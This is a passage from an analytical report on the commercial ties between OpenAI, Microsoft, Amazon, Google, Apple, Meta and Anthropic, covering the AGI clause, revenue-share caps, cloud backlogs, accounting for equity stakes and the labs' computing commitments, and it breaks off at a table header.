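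OpenAI (2025) lists the other terms of the agreement, which the companies completed on 28 October. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032, two years longer than under the 2023 contract, and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing limits well above what the leading models of the time had needed. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and accepted that the licence would not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

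OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own, because a panel had to verify the claim. Under the longer licence, Microsoft would keep receiving new models until 2032 even if the panel agreed. But verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and the revenue share. At OpenAI's late 2026 revenue of about $50 billion a year, a 20% share comes to about $10 billion annually, so OpenAI still had a strong reason to want the panel to agree.

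Microsoft has weaker rights to OpenAI's research than to its products. OpenAI defines research IP as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems, including models intended only for internal use or research. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to research IP lasts until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. On the plain wording, Microsoft has a claim to models that OpenAI keeps in-house, but for less time than to the models OpenAI sells. Nolan reads the terms as excluding the weights and core architecture of research models. If she is right, OpenAI could keep its strongest model from Microsoft by not releasing it. That matters more now that OpenAI reportedly has models far more powerful than the ones it sells.

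Nolan thought Microsoft had won significant concessions, and the analyst Zeus Kerravala told her that Microsoft had given up a cloud exclusivity it was struggling to honour in exchange for long-term access to the technology. That seems right. Microsoft used a veto it had held since 2019 to get two more years of models, protection against the AGI clause and a stake with no cap on its returns. OpenAI got the freedom to raise money like an ordinary company, which it urgently needed, and to buy computing anywhere. Six days later it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

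### The dispute over Amazon

Under the October agreement, API products that OpenAI developed with other companies still had to run on Azure, while its other products could run on any cloud. That distinction was bound to cause trouble, because a product sold as a finished service may still call OpenAI's models through something much like an API.

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, whose models it wanted for its own cloud. OpenAI expanded its Amazon contract by $100 billion over eight years and made Amazon the only outside cloud distributor of its Frontier platform. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft had considered suing both companies on the grounds that the deal breached its exclusive cloud partnership (CRN, *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*).

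The dispute probably depended on which kind of product Frontier was. OpenAI could argue that it was a platform, which OpenAI was free to run anywhere, while Microsoft could argue that the agents built on it were just a new way of selling access to the models. Neither company published its legal reasoning, so it's hard to say who would have won.

Microsoft complained but took no legal action, according to Foley. A lawsuit would have been awkward even if Microsoft had a good case, since OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders. OpenAI also had a reason to settle, because winning a case after two years would not have helped it much in reaching business customers. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in an April memo that the original partnership had constrained its ability to reach them, according to Quartz, citing CNBC.

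On 27 April 2026 the companies announced an amendment that settled the matter by ending exclusivity. OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but PPC Land notes that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products reach Azure first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley takes this to mean that Microsoft is either unable or unwilling to support them. Read literally, the clause requires both, so Microsoft might be able to keep getting a product first by promising to support it, even if Azure can't run it yet.

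Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI ended, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Reaching AGI therefore no longer affects the payments, and Willison concludes that the whole AGI clause is dead. Two months before the April announcement, the companies had said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. The April announcement does not mention the panel or research rights, so a verified AGI could in principle still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030, though the clause has little other effect left.

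### What the $38 billion cap is worth

The companies published neither the percentage nor the cap. The 20% figure for the April deal came from a source who spoke to CNBC. The Information first reported the cap on 11 May, putting it at $38 billion and citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters repeated the report the same day in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) but could not verify it. Later articles repeat The Information's number, so they don't confirm it independently.

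Paying 20% of its revenue, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion. At about $50 billion of revenue a year, that would take nearly four years, until early 2030. Without a cap, it would pay about $47 billion from May 2026 to the end of 2030, so the cap would save it only about $9 billion.

The cap matters a great deal if OpenAI grows quickly. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that it could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. The estimate implies uncapped payments of about $135 billion on revenue of $675 billion, an average of about $145 billion a year and nearly three times OpenAI's current rate. As a shareholder, Microsoft would recover about $26 billion of the $97 billion in the value of its shares, on the crude assumption that a 27% stake is worth 27% of whatever OpenAI saves.

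In exchange, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on the AGI clause. Under the October terms, they would have stopped when the panel verified AGI, and models were improving fast enough that this was a real possibility before 2030. Microsoft traded an income that might have become very large or ended suddenly for a smaller one that it can count on unless OpenAI runs out of money.

Analysts at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, disagreed about the amendment's wider effect. Wes Miller saw it partly as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. David Berry thought it suited Microsoft, which could now choose the best models while OpenAI had to be the best to attract cloud providers. Berry's point is weakened by the fact that Microsoft was already offering Claude before April. The amendment changed OpenAI's options much more than Microsoft's. For the first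 time since 2019, companies could get GPT models on Amazon's or Google's cloud, and Microsoft had no contractual way to stop it.

OpenAI therefore gained more in April, especially if it grows fast, but Microsoft got a reasonable price for exclusivity that had become hard to enforce. A positive verdict from the panel would have ended that exclusivity without any payment.

### The terms since April

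The April terms still appear to be in force. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), published after Microsoft's October results, describes a less exclusive relationship in which the $250 billion Azure commitment still stands. In November, with OpenAI's permission, Microsoft published its model's score on OpenAI's test, which suggests the two companies were still cooperating under the agreement.

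OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft will stop at the end of 2030, or earlier if they reach the cap. Microsoft's right to see the research methods OpenAI uses to train its models will also end by then. In 2031 and 2032, the last two years of the licence, Microsoft will have access only to models and products, and will share in OpenAI's sales only through its stake. If it wants OpenAI's models after that, it will have to negotiate without the veto it used in 2025, unless a similar right survived the restructuring.

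## Who relies on whom for revenue and computing capacity

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Microsoft put Claude into Copilot and released two sets of its own MAI models, so it needed OpenAI's models less. Over the same period, OpenAI became a much bigger customer. Microsoft's annual report shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, an average of $6 billion a quarter. Revenue from OpenAI in the following quarter was $10 billion, according to Bishop, who took the figure from Microsoft's quarterly filing.

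Those sales came to 7.3% of Microsoft's revenue for the year and about 11% for the September quarter, when total revenue was $92.3 billion. In that quarter Microsoft earned more from OpenAI than from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. Microsoft states in its annual report that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in any of the last three financial years. If OpenAI keeps buying at the September-quarter rate, it will exceed 10% in the year to June 2027.

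OpenAI probably matters even more to Microsoft's growth. If Microsoft's quarterly revenue from OpenAI rose at a steady rate, it was about $4.2 billion in the September 2025 quarter and has grown by $5.8 billion since. Microsoft's total quarterly revenue rose by about $14.7 billion over the same period, so OpenAI would account for roughly 40% of the increase.

### Cloud sales and revenue share

These figures combine what OpenAI pays for Azure with the share of its sales that it owes Microsoft under their contract. The breakdown is still unclear, according to 24matins, but a rough split is possible. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the September quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At the reported rate of 20%, it owed Microsoft about $2 billion of that. The other $8 billion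 or so would be for Azure.

In October, Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time. Bishop's (2026) *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* reports a total of $33.2 billion, up 48% from a year earlier. OpenAI's estimated $8 billion in purchases would be about 24% of that. The same rough method puts OpenAI's Azure purchases at $3.5 billion a year earlier, so without OpenAI, Azure would still have grown by about a third. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that revenue from Foundry more than tripled over the year.

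If OpenAI moves work to another cloud, Microsoft's Azure income falls, but its income from a share of OpenAI's sales does not. If ChatGPT loses subscribers, Microsoft's income from that share falls at once, and its cloud income probably falls later.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

In August, Corden (2026) publicised an estimate that around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* attributes the finding to Microsoft itself. But Microsoft had disclosed only the $24.1 billion from OpenAI. Its total AI revenue for the year, about $34 billion, is an inference.

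The $34 billion can be rebuilt from one sentence. In April, Microsoft (2026) reported that its AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. A run rate is a recent period's revenue multiplied up to a full year, so $37 billion implies $9.25 billion in the March quarter. Growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter. Working backwards and forwards at that pace gives these estimates:

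| Quarter ending | Estimated AI revenue |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.2 billion |
| December 2025 | $7.6 billion |
| March 2026 | $9.25 billion |
| June 2026 | $11.3 billion |
| Year | about $34 billion |

Dividing $24.1 billion by $34.3 billion gives 70%.

This estimate assumes steady growth and depends on how Microsoft calculates the run rate. If the company annualised March alone and not the whole quarter, the year's total falls to about $32 billion and OpenAI's share rises to 75%. Microsoft also hasn't defined its "AI business". If that total excludes the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, the OpenAI figure should exclude it too. OpenAI's sales over the year were probably about $22 billion, so it would have paid Microsoft a little over $4 billion of that, which leaves about $19.8 billion of cloud sales to OpenAI. Some of those may have been for ordinary storage and processors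 that Microsoft doesn't count as AI.

| Microsoft's AI revenue for the year | OpenAI's share, counting all $24.1 billion | OpenAI's share, without revenue share |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 80% | 66% |
| $34 billion | 71% | 58% |
| $40 billion | 60% | 50% |

A reasonable central guess for OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business is around 70%, within a range of about 50% to 80%. Even at the low end, no other customer can be nearly as important to that business.

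The 7% or 11% of total revenue is the better measure of whether Microsoft as a whole could survive losing OpenAI, while the 70% matters for judging whether its AI spending is paying off. On the central guess, customers other than OpenAI bought about $10 billion of AI from Microsoft in a year. Microsoft spent more than $145 billion on capital projects that year, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. The comparison is a little unfair because data centres last for years and not all of them run AI, but the gap is large.

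### A backlog that nearly doubled

Microsoft's remaining performance obligation, or backlog, is revenue that customers have contracted for but Microsoft hasn't yet earned. Its commercial backlog was $678 billion at the end of June 2026. Microsoft told investors in July that this was 84% more than a year earlier, but only 25% more excluding OpenAI.

Microsoft's backlog grew from $392 billion at the end of September 2025 to $625 billion three months later, as the company reported in January 2026. Most of the increase came from OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment of October 2025. OpenAI accounted for 45% of the $625 billion, or about $281 billion, and the rest had grown 28% in a year, according to StatementDog's Chinese summary of the January call, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

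OpenAI's share of the backlog in June 2026 isn't public, but the growth rates allow an estimate. The January figures imply that OpenAI accounted for about $30 billion of the backlog at the end of 2024. If that amount was about the same in June 2025, other customers accounted for $338 billion. With 25% growth, their backlog would be $423 billion in June 2026, leaving $255 billion for OpenAI, or 38% of the total.

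Anthropic's $30 billion Azure order also accounts for some of the remaining growth. If the whole order was still in the June backlog, customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic increased their commitments by about 16%.

Most of the growth in Microsoft's backlog is in revenue due more than a year out. In September 2026 Microsoft expected to earn about 30% of its $677 billion backlog, or $203 billion, within 12 months. That near-term part grew 29%, according to AlphaSense, while the part due later roughly doubled, from about $235 billion to $474 billion. The revenue customers owe for next year's computing is fairly safe, but the later revenue depends on what OpenAI can afford around 2030.

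The backlog's annual growth rate is about to drop. The backlog was flat between June and September, even though Microsoft signed another large Azure commitment in the quarter. If it is still $677 billion at the end of December, its annual growth will be 8%, because the year-earlier figure will include OpenAI's $250 billion. That drop will not by itself mean that demand has weakened. The 84% growth rate included OpenAI's commitment and did not mean that ordinary customers had nearly doubled their orders.

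### What the stake adds to Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had shrunk from 27% to about 25% by June 2026, mostly because OpenAI sold new shares to other investors. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it has committed.

Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value, which makes the stake's effect on profit hard to interpret. Each quarter, Microsoft calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in OpenAI's own accounts, and records the change as a gain or loss. The price investors would pay for OpenAI's shares doesn't directly enter the calculation.

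An example with invented numbers shows how Microsoft can record a gain when its stake shrinks. Suppose OpenAI has net assets of $20 billion, of which Microsoft would receive 27%, or $5.4 billion. New investors then pay OpenAI $80 billion for shares, which raises net assets to $100 billion and cuts Microsoft's percentage to 25%. Microsoft's claim is now $25 billion, so it books a gain of $19.6 billion, although it has sold nothing and OpenAI has earned nothing. The real calculation is more complicated because some investors would be paid before others.

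Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has caused swings in its results. The stake reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter, before OpenAI's restructuring, and increased it by $7.6 billion in the December quarter, after the restructuring. In the September 2026 quarter, the effect was a gain of $207 million, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. OpenAI was losing billions at the time, so money from other investors probably offset Microsoft's share of the losses.

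### What OpenAI can afford

In the September 2026 quarter, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion from all its customers, and Microsoft recorded roughly the same amount in revenue from OpenAI.

OpenAI could do this because investors covered the rest of its costs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, which puts its adjusted costs at about $21 billion. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, if the two companies count the payments in the same way.

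An estimate of OpenAI's loss a year earlier is similar, but it isn't directly comparable. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* relays an inference by The Register, which divided Microsoft's $3.1 billion hit in the September 2025 quarter by its 27% stake to get about $11.5 billion. The $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure, so OpenAI's loss was probably larger. That loss may also have included items that an adjusted operating loss leaves out, so the two numbers don't show that OpenAI's losses are shrinking.

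OpenAI now rents or plans to use computing from several suppliers.

| Supplier | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion of additional Azure services, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38 billion contract from November 2025, expanded by $100 billion over eight years in February 2026; two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips |
| SoftBank, Oracle and MGX | Stargate, a data centre venture that planned to spend an initial $100 billion |
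| Google | Cloud services, since 2025 |
| Cerebras | Very fast chips for serving models |

The annual cost of these promises depends on their timing, and the companies haven't published a deadline for the $250 billion. If OpenAI has until its licence to Microsoft expires at the end of 2032, it must spend about $35 billion a year on Azure, slightly more than its current rate of about $32 billion. If it has five years, it must spend $50 billion a year. The Amazon contracts add about $17 billion a year if OpenAI spreads the spending evenly.

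Even on the slower schedule, OpenAI owes the two cloud providers about $52 billion a year, roughly equal to its annualized revenue of $50 billion, and it must also pay its staff and other suppliers. These commitments make sense only if OpenAI keeps growing. It has been growing very quickly, and if its revenue doubles again, the same bills will take about half of it. But revenue barely changed in October and November.

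Amazon's investment of up to $50 billion would cover a little over a year of losses at the September rate. OpenAI will therefore have to raise money regularly or cut its costs, and computing is the largest cost it could cut.

### The worry about circular financing

Newsquawk raises the concern that Microsoft may be paying for some of its own AI sales, because it part-owns and has funded its largest AI customer, OpenAI. In earlier technology booms, some suppliers lent money to customers or invested in them, and the customers used that money to buy the suppliers' products. Sales collapsed when the funding stopped.

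The simplest form of that worry doesn't fit Microsoft's recent accounts. Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion into OpenAI by September 2025 and $11.9 billion by June 2026, an increase of about $0.3 billion in nine months. Its revenue from OpenAI over the full year was $24.1 billion, so very little of that revenue can have been Microsoft's own new investment coming back. The worry applied better in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI was smaller and Microsoft was its main source of money.

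In the September quarter, OpenAI paid for a little under half of its costs with money from customers and the rest with money from investors or cash it had raised earlier. If the same proportions apply to what it pays Microsoft, more than $5 billion of Microsoft's quarterly revenue, nearly 6% of the total, depends on investors' willingness to keep funding OpenAI.

Funding rounds also help Microsoft's results in two ways. When outsiders buy OpenAI shares at a high price, Microsoft can book a gain on its stake, and when OpenAI spends the money on Azure, Microsoft books revenue. Both entries are legitimate, and the revenue becomes cash once OpenAI pays. But both would disappear if investors lost confidence, so they don't diversify Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI.

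Unpaid bills would be an early sign of trouble. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, half of what Microsoft had invested in it over seven years. If Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was about $8 billion that quarter, the debt equals a little over two months of that revenue. Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days, so OpenAI seems to be paying a little slowly, unless its revenue-share payments are due later than its cloud bills.

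A rise in the balance OpenAI owes wouldn't be alarming on its own. If OpenAI keeps paying at the same speed, a quarter with $10 billion in sales would leave about $7.4 billion outstanding. It would be more worrying if the balance grew much faster than sales.

### If OpenAI moves work away or cannot pay

OpenAI could put more of its new work on Amazon's or Google's machines while still meeting its $250 billion spending commitment to Microsoft. If it moved half its current Azure work, Microsoft would lose about $4 billion a quarter, or 12% of Azure's revenue, but would keep its roughly $2 billion share of OpenAI's sales. The commitment limits how much work OpenAI can move, although OpenAI could postpone the spending if there are no yearly minimums.

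If OpenAI failed to pay, it would cost Microsoft much more. If Microsoft lost the whole $10 billion a quarter and its costs stayed the same, its quarterly operating income of $45.9 billion would fall by 22%. It would also have to write off some of the unpaid bills and perhaps its stake in OpenAI, and about 38% of its backlog would be in doubt.

Microsoft says it could use the capacity for others. When an analyst asked about the concentration of AI contracts in October 2025, Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft's cloud machines were highly flexible and could serve its own products as well as outside customers. Millward reported that he called this strategy "fungible". Nadella also told investors that Microsoft had turned down some large deals and that each refusal seemed better the next day.

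There is good evidence that Microsoft could find other uses for the machines. On the same call, Amy Hood said that Azure was short of capacity and would have earned more with a larger supply, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Microsoft was prioritising its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub. A year later, late deliveries from outside data centre suppliers were still limiting Azure. The hardware is also adaptable, since Microsoft's Maia 200 chip now runs both OpenAI and MAI models.

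If Microsoft rented out three quarters of OpenAI's capacity at a 20% discount, it would recover $4.8 billion of the lost $8 billion a quarter. With the revenue share also gone, its operating income would fall by about 11% instead of 22%, a painful loss but one Microsoft could afford.

How much Microsoft recovered by reselling the capacity would depend on why OpenAI had stopped paying. If customers had moved from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic would need more computing capacity and might rent the same machines. If customers or investors had lost interest in AI generally, other labs would be cutting back too, and Amazon, Google and Oracle would also have spare capacity to sell.

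In January an analyst pointed out that the average backlog contract lasted 2.5 years, while Microsoft spreads the cost of its hardware over six. Microsoft replied, according to StatementDog, that customers had already booked most of the chips and that the contracts for graphics chips mostly covered the chips' useful life. This reply addresses the concern that contracts will end before the hardware does, but not the concern about OpenAI, which is the largest of the customers whose contracts are supposed to protect Microsoft.

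The risk from the chips also passes soonest. About two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the June 2026 quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, so Microsoft could cut its spending fairly quickly by not replacing them. Its property commitments last much longer. As of June, Microsoft had agreed to $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres. They start between the 2027 and 2033 financial years and run for up to 20 years, well past the end of OpenAI's revenue-share payments in 2030. Some depend on conditions that the landlords or builders may not meet, but Microsoft will owe rent on the others whether or not OpenAI is still a customer.

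Hood's remaining safeguard is that Microsoft can adjust how fast it equips data centres to match the delivery dates in its contracts. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the September quarter, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast. Outside capacity was arriving late, so the shortfall probably reflects delays more than caution about OpenAI.

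## How Amazon, Google, Apple and Meta have dealt with the same choice

Amazon's cloud backlog, like Microsoft's, depends on AI labs. AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, and OpenAI has agreed to spend $138 billion. If nearly all of that spending is still in the backlog, the two labs account for about 43% of the total. OpenAI makes up an estimated 38% of Microsoft's backlog, and Anthropic's $44.9 billion commitment to Azure brings the two labs' share to about 45%.

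A platform owner may want an AI lab as a supplier of models for its products, a customer for its chips and data centres, or an investment. Amazon and Google rent out computing, so they could want all three. Apple and Meta use their data centres mainly for their own products, so they have little reason to pay a lab to become their customer, which makes them a useful comparison.

### Amazon pays for both leading labs

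Amazon trains its own models, including the Nova family, but it still needs to sell other companies' models too. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, said in June that its models "haven't been at the frontier". He hoped to close the gap within a year, using Amazon's own chips and data. In December Amazon announced an open-weight model called Ergo and a new inference system, according to *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), from the Chinese site 金融界. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) takes these announcements as a sign that Amazon still wants to be more than a supplier of infrastructure.

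Amazon sells access to more than a hundred models through its Bedrock service. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, reports that Amazon plans to stay close to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers in regulated industries can now also run Anthropic's Claude in their own data centres on AWS systems, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026).

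Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, makes much the same argument as Satya Nadella. On the October earnings call, he said that six to eight models could be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years, according to Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026). The remaining 5% could still matter a lot, because if each of those workloads needs ten times as much computing as the others, together they make up about a third of all the computing used.

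Jassy has nevertheless paid heavily for ties to two labs. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in the deal that Microsoft considered challenging in court. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic at $161 billion at the November offering price. Converting all of Amazon's notes would raise the stake to 23.6%, but a contractual cap currently prevents that.

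Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote. In its filing, Anthropic says that "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting stock, which generally gains a vote only when they sell it to an unrelated buyer. Amazon can therefore profit from Anthropic's success, but it has nothing like the veto over major decisions that Microsoft obtained from OpenAI in 2019.

Amazon could lose either lab and still offer its customers the other's models. If it lost both, it would have only its own models and other companies' weaker ones. Filling its data centres would probably be easier than replacing the labs' models, at least for now. In July Jassy said Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or, probably, in 2027, according to Millward's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026).

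Large buyers for Amazon's Trainium chips would be harder to replace. A customer has to adapt its software before it can use a chip other than Nvidia's, and few companies buy enough computing to justify this. OpenAI plans to use two gigawatts of Trainium, which gives Amazon a very large, well-known customer to show to others. Amazon's whole chip business, which also includes general-purpose processors and networking chips, now has annualized revenue above $25 billion. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from the end of 2027, according to 鲍's (2026) Chinese account of the October call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

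### Google funds a rival to its own lab

Google needs an outside model much less than Amazon does because Google DeepMind trains Gemini. It has still invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini for many of the same business customers. That total includes roughly $10 billion invested at the November offering. Google's 13.4% stake was worth about $147 billion at the offering price.

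In return, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, about $16.5 billion a year. It also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for more computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, from suppliers that include Google. So Google gets a very large chip customer as well as shares.

Google may also be hedging against Gemini falling behind Claude. If that happened, Google would lose some model customers, but its shares in Anthropic should rise in value and Anthropic would still pay to use its machines. This hedge makes sense only if one lab might pull ahead, since a company that expected all leading models to stay equally good and cheap would have no reason to pay for a share in any one lab's future profits.

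Google could stop using Claude in its own products without much trouble, and it doesn't depend heavily on revenue from Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum yearly payments at 4.1% of revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 1.5% for Amazon. OpenAI accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter. This comparison slightly understates Google's and Amazon's dependence on AI labs, because Anthropic may spend more than the minimum and Amazon also sells to OpenAI.

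Google, Amazon and Microsoft all earn a fee when they sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and 44% in the first nine months, which implies a share of about 40% in the third quarter. The share had risen in every earlier period for which figures exist, so Anthropic may be starting to need the clouds' sales forces less, though one quarter is weak evidence.

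### What the labs must do for the money

The conditions on further funding give some idea of what each investor wants. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. Google offered up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue. Buying shares at the offering reduced that amount by up to $10 billion.

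Amazon's condition fits a company that wants a bigger customer, while Google's fits an investor tracking a business's growth. As disclosed, neither condition depends on Claude's quality or on keeping it from other clouds. However, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, units of capacity and chip prices, so outsiders can't see all the terms.

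Anthropic can't easily get out of these agreements. If it spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it must generally pay the difference. It can end the contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. The Microsoft agreement also lets it cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

### What the US regulator found in 2025

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, came out in January 2025 and covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The report was a study of the market and did not decide whether any company had broken the law.

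It found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and, in some cases, a share of the lab's revenue. They also held various rights to be consulted, control certain decisions or receive exclusive terms. The agreements required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, so some of the money returned to the investor as sales.

Under the deals, a lab could also get discounted computing, while the cloud company might get access to the lab's models or to confidential details about its technology and finances. The staff warned that this could give the cloud companies sensitive information that others couldn't get. They also thought the deals might make it harder for labs to change suppliers and for other AI developers to obtain computing and skilled engineers.

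Since then, exclusive rights have weakened, but spending commitments have grown far beyond what the FTC described. OpenAI can now sell on any cloud, and all three large clouds sell Claude. In 2025, FTC staff were concerned that a lab had to spend much of an investment on purchases from the investor. Anthropic must now spend several times what Amazon and Google have invested in it.

Cloud companies' access to the labs' information is still a concern. Anthropic warns its investors that these companies might learn things that help their own competing models, and might give scarce computing to other labs they have invested in. The second risk is real because Amazon now owns shares in two competing labs. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, told Axios in November that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

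### Apple rents a competitor's model

Apple needs a model for its own products and has little else to gain from a lab. Its assistant, Siri, had fallen behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini. Apple presented the new assistant, Siri AI, in June. Other Apple features also use the Gemini models, according to Lovejoy (2026) in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*. Siri AI still ran on the Gemini models in late November, according to The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*.

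Neither Apple nor Google has published the price, but Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. That is roughly 0.25% of Apple's annual revenue, or less than 50 cents for each of its more than two billion active devices. Google pays Apple far more for access to the same customers. In 2022 it paid about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the US antitrust case over search.

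Bloomberg also reported that Apple had compared Google's models with Anthropic's, thought Anthropic's were better and chose Google because its deal made more financial sense. If that is right, Apple gave up some quality for a better price, and it could do so because at least two labs had models good enough for an assistant. This would be the clearest case of a platform owner treating models as close substitutes.

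Olson (2026) argues in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that, through its deal with Google, Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Joux (2026) points out in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* that Google's models now run on both iPhones and Android phones, though Apple doesn't use the Gemini name for its assistant.

Selling the assistant under the Siri name makes it easier for Apple to switch model suppliers. Customers may never notice which company's model answers, so Apple keeps them if it changes supplier. It would still have to rebuild and test its Gemini-based models for a product that has to work on a very large number of devices. Apple could probably switch within a year or two, but is unlikely to do so within weeks. Google could raise the price at renewal by roughly what that work would cost Apple, but a much larger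 increase would give Apple a reason to leave.

### Meta gave up free models for an expensive lab

Luke Sernau thought Meta was the clear winner from the 2023 leak of LLaMA. Meta published the weights of later Llama models, and for about two years it was the strongest example of a platform owner trying to make models a cheap commodity. It had good reason to try, because it earns its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram and doesn't need to sell models.

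Meta then changed its strategy. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and in June Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI organisation, and offered some researchers very high pay to join. In April 2026 it released its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights.

Meta also spends heavily on computing capacity from other companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts Meta's signed contracts at $65.2 billion, the fourth largest total on its list. These contracts cover more than the new lab's work and are in addition to Meta's own data centres.

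The spending brought Meta's Muse Spark to within four months of the leading model on Epoch's index. A rich company can apparently return to within a few months of the leaders by spending heavily. That expense makes building a lab a possible route for Microsoft or Google but not for most software companies.

Meta could have rented a model, as Apple did, or used another company's open weights. Its decision to pay for its own lab instead suggests that it didn't trust others to provide good enough models on acceptable terms. But Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, has said he wants to build "superintelligence", so he might have paid for a lab even if good models had been easy to rent.

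### Are they paying for models or for customers?

If models were fully interchangeable, platforms should not pay extra for ties to particular labs. They would still buy models, but from whichever lab was cheapest. Apple's choice comes fairly close to that. Amazon and Google have each paid labs tens of billions of dollars, which at first looks like strong evidence that particular labs matter.

Alternatively, Amazon and Google may have invested in the labs to gain customers for their data centres. The table compares what each platform invested with what the lab agreed to buy. For illustration, the last column assumes that the cloud company earns 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales.

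| Investor and lab | Platform's investment | Lab's agreed purchases | Purchases per dollar invested | Profit at a 30% margin |
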